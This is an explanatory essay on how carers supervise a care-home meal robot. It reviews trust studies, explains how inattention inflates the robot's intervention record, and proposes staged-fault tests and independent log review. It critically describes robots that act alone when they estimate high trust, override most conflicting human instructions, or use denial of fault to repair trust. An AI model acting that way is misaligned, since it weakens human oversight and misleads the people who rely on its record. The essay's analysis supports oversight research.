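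People in online mazes were more cautious. In *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner and colleagues (2018) offered players a $1 bonus for getting out quickly with a robot's guidance. After the robot guided them badly, players reported less trust, but their decisions to follow it fell by only 30%. When being too slow meant their simulated character would die, those decisions fell by 50%, which roughly matched the trust they reported. Some players who distrusted the robot kept following it because they considered a poor guide better than none. Likewise, a carer who complains about the meal robot may still depend on it, so a staff survey could underestimate that reliance.

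In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) varied when a robot became unreliable. Participants took a real robot through a slalom course while doing other tasks. They could let it drive itself or share the driving, and at times the researchers made it turn the wrong way. These drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often they switched driving modes, but trust depended more on people's own actions than on the robot's performance.

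Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* and found that only 39 of 400 mode changes were responses to a warning about a wrong turn. People also took longer to respond to a drop in reliability when the drop came early in a run. Among participants who responded to warnings, those who had received more warnings trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but used full autonomy more (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people could not tell the robot's failures from their own and chose the easier way to drive. If carers react similarly, their supervision may be weakest in the robot's first weeks and during busy lunches.

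People may follow a robot even when they could easily check its advice. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013), 12 people walked through a floor maze simple enough to solve by looking ahead. They ignored only 38 of the robot's 514 directions, although it misled each of them in one run. The number is low partly because the robot changed its route whenever someone left it.

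More recent studies have found both too much and too little trust. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot, many even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. Making the robot more transparent did not prevent this. By contrast, students in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors in construction-style tasks. Expressive apologies made them feel better about the robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability.

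Most of these experiments involved short sessions, often with students, so they cannot predict how a carer will behave after six months. But they give good reason to expect a supervisor's responses to depend on urgency, workload and the stakes, as well as on the robot's reliability.

### How inattention improves the robot's record

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) measured how often people stopped a simulated robot arm as it collected objects from shelves. The arm failed at 25% of the hard ones. The researchers estimated when trust was high or low from the behaviour of 33 supervisors. Supervisors with high trust stopped 6% of the robot's attempts at hard objects, and those with low trust stopped 57%. The low-trust figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, but supervisors still stopped the same robot far more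 often when their trust was low.

Neither rate measures the robot's reliability. At 6%, supervisors let most failures happen, and at 57% they must have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded. Eide and Holt count only interventions that the robot's behaviour made necessary. But once a carer has stopped the arm, nobody can be sure whether it would have spilled the soup.

Suppose the meal robot needs 0.5 interventions per 100 hours, twice the limit for working unwatched. Its chance of passing the 400-hour test rises as the carer notices less:

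| Share of problems the carer notices | Average interventions recorded in 400 hours | Chance of passing with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 41% |
| Half | 1.0 | 74% |
| One in five | 0.4 | 94% |

The effect can reinforce itself, because a clean record encourages the carer to watch less closely and miss more problems, which keeps the record clean. A competence-aware robot would also count each missed problem as an action the supervisor saw no reason to override, making work at level 3 look safer than it is.

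Staying alert is hard even for people with nothing else to do. Mangalindan and colleagues discarded data from six of their 39 participants for behaviour such as inattention, constantly checking their phones or failing to follow basic instructions, although the session lasted only about an hour. A carer would have to watch the robot while doing other work, such as serving lunch, and would need to step in only about once in 67 days if the robot just met the limit.

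### Robots that adapt to trust

Some robots estimate a supervisor's trust to decide when to ask for help. Mangalindan and colleagues gave their robot three points for a successful attempt, one for asking for help and none if the supervisor interrupted, and deducted four for a failure. The robot has a 75% chance of success with a hard object, so an uninterrupted attempt earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking earns one point, so an attempt is better only if the chance that the supervisor won't interrupt exceeds 80%. The robot therefore asks for help with hard objects unless it estimates at least a 73% probability that the supervisor's trust is high.

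In a second experiment, with usable data from 18 participants, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that never asked. Participants also reported more trust in the robot that used the policy. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) studies a similar choice in a simulated hospital, where a worker counting medicines either lets a robot deliver them or steers it. The robot succeeds 75% of the time when it works alone.

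*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes a way to infer trust from the timing of a person's commands and questions. In a simulated earthquake rescue, robots adjusted their autonomy to the estimated trust and explained their decisions when trust was low. The adaptive robots had a higher success rate, almost 100%, and needed fewer commands than robots with fixed autonomy, and all 16 participants preferred them.

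These results make a reasonable case for adapting to trust. A carer who distrusts the robot may interrupt its lunch delivery so often that it saves her no work. If the robot asks for help with the difficult steps, she keeps control of them and can leave the rest to it.

However, the robot in Mangalindan and colleagues' study fails with a quarter of the hard objects whether or not the supervisor trusts it. Its policy makes it work alone when her trust is high, which is also when she is least likely to stop a mistake. The scoring contributes to this because the penalty for a failure is only four points. If it were five, an attempt would be worth only 0.94 points even with a fully trusting supervisor, and asking for help would always be better. Scalding a resident is much worse than dropping a can, so it would need a larger penalty.

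The robot may also mistake distraction for trust. When a supervisor is looking at a phone and does not intervene, the robot counts this as reliance. The model had little chance to learn the difference because the researchers had removed visibly inattentive participants from its data.

Li and Zhang's approach raises a further problem because they define autonomy as the probability that the robot follows its own plan when a human instruction conflicts with it. At an autonomy level of 0.9, it would obey only one such instruction in ten. Their robots also try to repair lost trust, using methods that include apologising, explaining and denying fault. A faulty robot could therefore talk a carer out of a justified doubt. Two participants wanted a manual override, and the meal robot needs one that works however much its supervisor trusts it.

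The robot would be safer if its trust estimate could add precautions but never remove any. If a carer seems to trust the robot more than its record justifies, the robot can wait until she is looking or ask her to check the next step. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* suggests switching to human confirmation after a set number of errors. This has the advantage of depending on what the robot did.

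The home would also need to compare carers' trust in the robot with its performance. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on whether a robot would put a water bottle in the bin and lost $2 of their payout each time they bet on the robot and it failed. Carers could predict how many times the robot will need help over the next 100 deliveries. If they predict one and a careful review finds five, they trust it too much.

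### Remote operators in the home

Some home robots have supervisors whom the household never meets. Merritt (2025) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that 1X's NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter. For complicated chores, such as cleaning a bathroom, owners had to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset control the robot and see through its cameras. 1X says it has privacy safeguards.

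An owner can agree to let a remote operator see into the home, but that agreement does not cover a visiting friend or a cleaner. In the care home, each resident should decide whether an operator may see into her room. If she has advanced dementia, someone with legal authority must decide for her. A resident who refuses should still get her lunch, from a carer if necessary. The home should ask separately for consent to live help and for consent to the company keeping the video to train other robots. The robot should show clearly when somebody is connected, so that residents know they are being observed and can object.

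People are poor at detecting when a robot is getting hidden help. Mason and colleagues told participants that their robot was giving directions autonomously, when an experimenter was sending the directions from a laptop. A household could similarly credit a robot with its operator's skills. Suppose a robot finishes 97 of 100 chores, but an operator takes over during 30 of them. The robot has completed at most 70 alone. If the company later employs fewer operators, the household may find that its robot suddenly performs much worse.

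Hidden help would also make the meal robot's record misleading. If the manufacturer's staff free it from the lift sill every morning, the carers may see 400 hours without an intervention. The home's contract should require the manufacturer to log every remote takeover, including brief corrections. The home should count a takeover as an intervention if the robot's behaviour made it necessary.

Remote supervisors can also overtrust a robot. According to a project report reproduced by Grantome, covering research that included Desai and colleagues' work, operators trusted a robot more when they were less aware of its situation. An operator with a narrow camera view might therefore be most confident when a resident is standing just out of view.

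### Testing the supervisors

The home can measure how closely carers watch the robot by staging faults. For example, the robot might carry an empty bowl towards the wrong room or start to put a tray down beyond the edge of a table. Residents should be out of the robot's reach, the safety-rated controller should stay on, and a second person should be ready to stop the robot. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays.

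If a carer catches 12 of 20 staged faults, one recorded intervention in 400 hours suggests that about 1.7 were needed. That is 0.42 per 100 hours, above the limit of 0.25. Twenty tests give a rough correction, because the carer's true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. The tests may make them more attentive, so supervision could deteriorate if the home stops testing. The robot's software must label the staged faults so that the robot does not learn from the carer's responses to them.

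Somebody independent of the manager and the manufacturer should also review the logs, without knowing where carers intervened. A random sample is an inefficient way to find rare problems. If the reviewer checked 300 of the trial's 8,000 deliveries at random and found nothing wrong, about 80 deliveries could still contain a problem, so the reviewer should also look at the closest passes, the hardest stops and the longest delays. Records of distance and speed are often enough for this, so a stranger need not watch video from residents' bedrooms.

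The carers' and the reviewer's findings can be used to estimate how many problems both missed. If carers catch *a* problems, the reviewer finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab/m*. Suppose carers catch six problems over several months and the reviewer finds ten, four of which the carers also caught. The estimated total is 15, and the two lists contain 12 different problems, so both missed about three. The true number is probably higher, because some problems are hard for anyone to notice, such as a resident flinching outside the camera's view.
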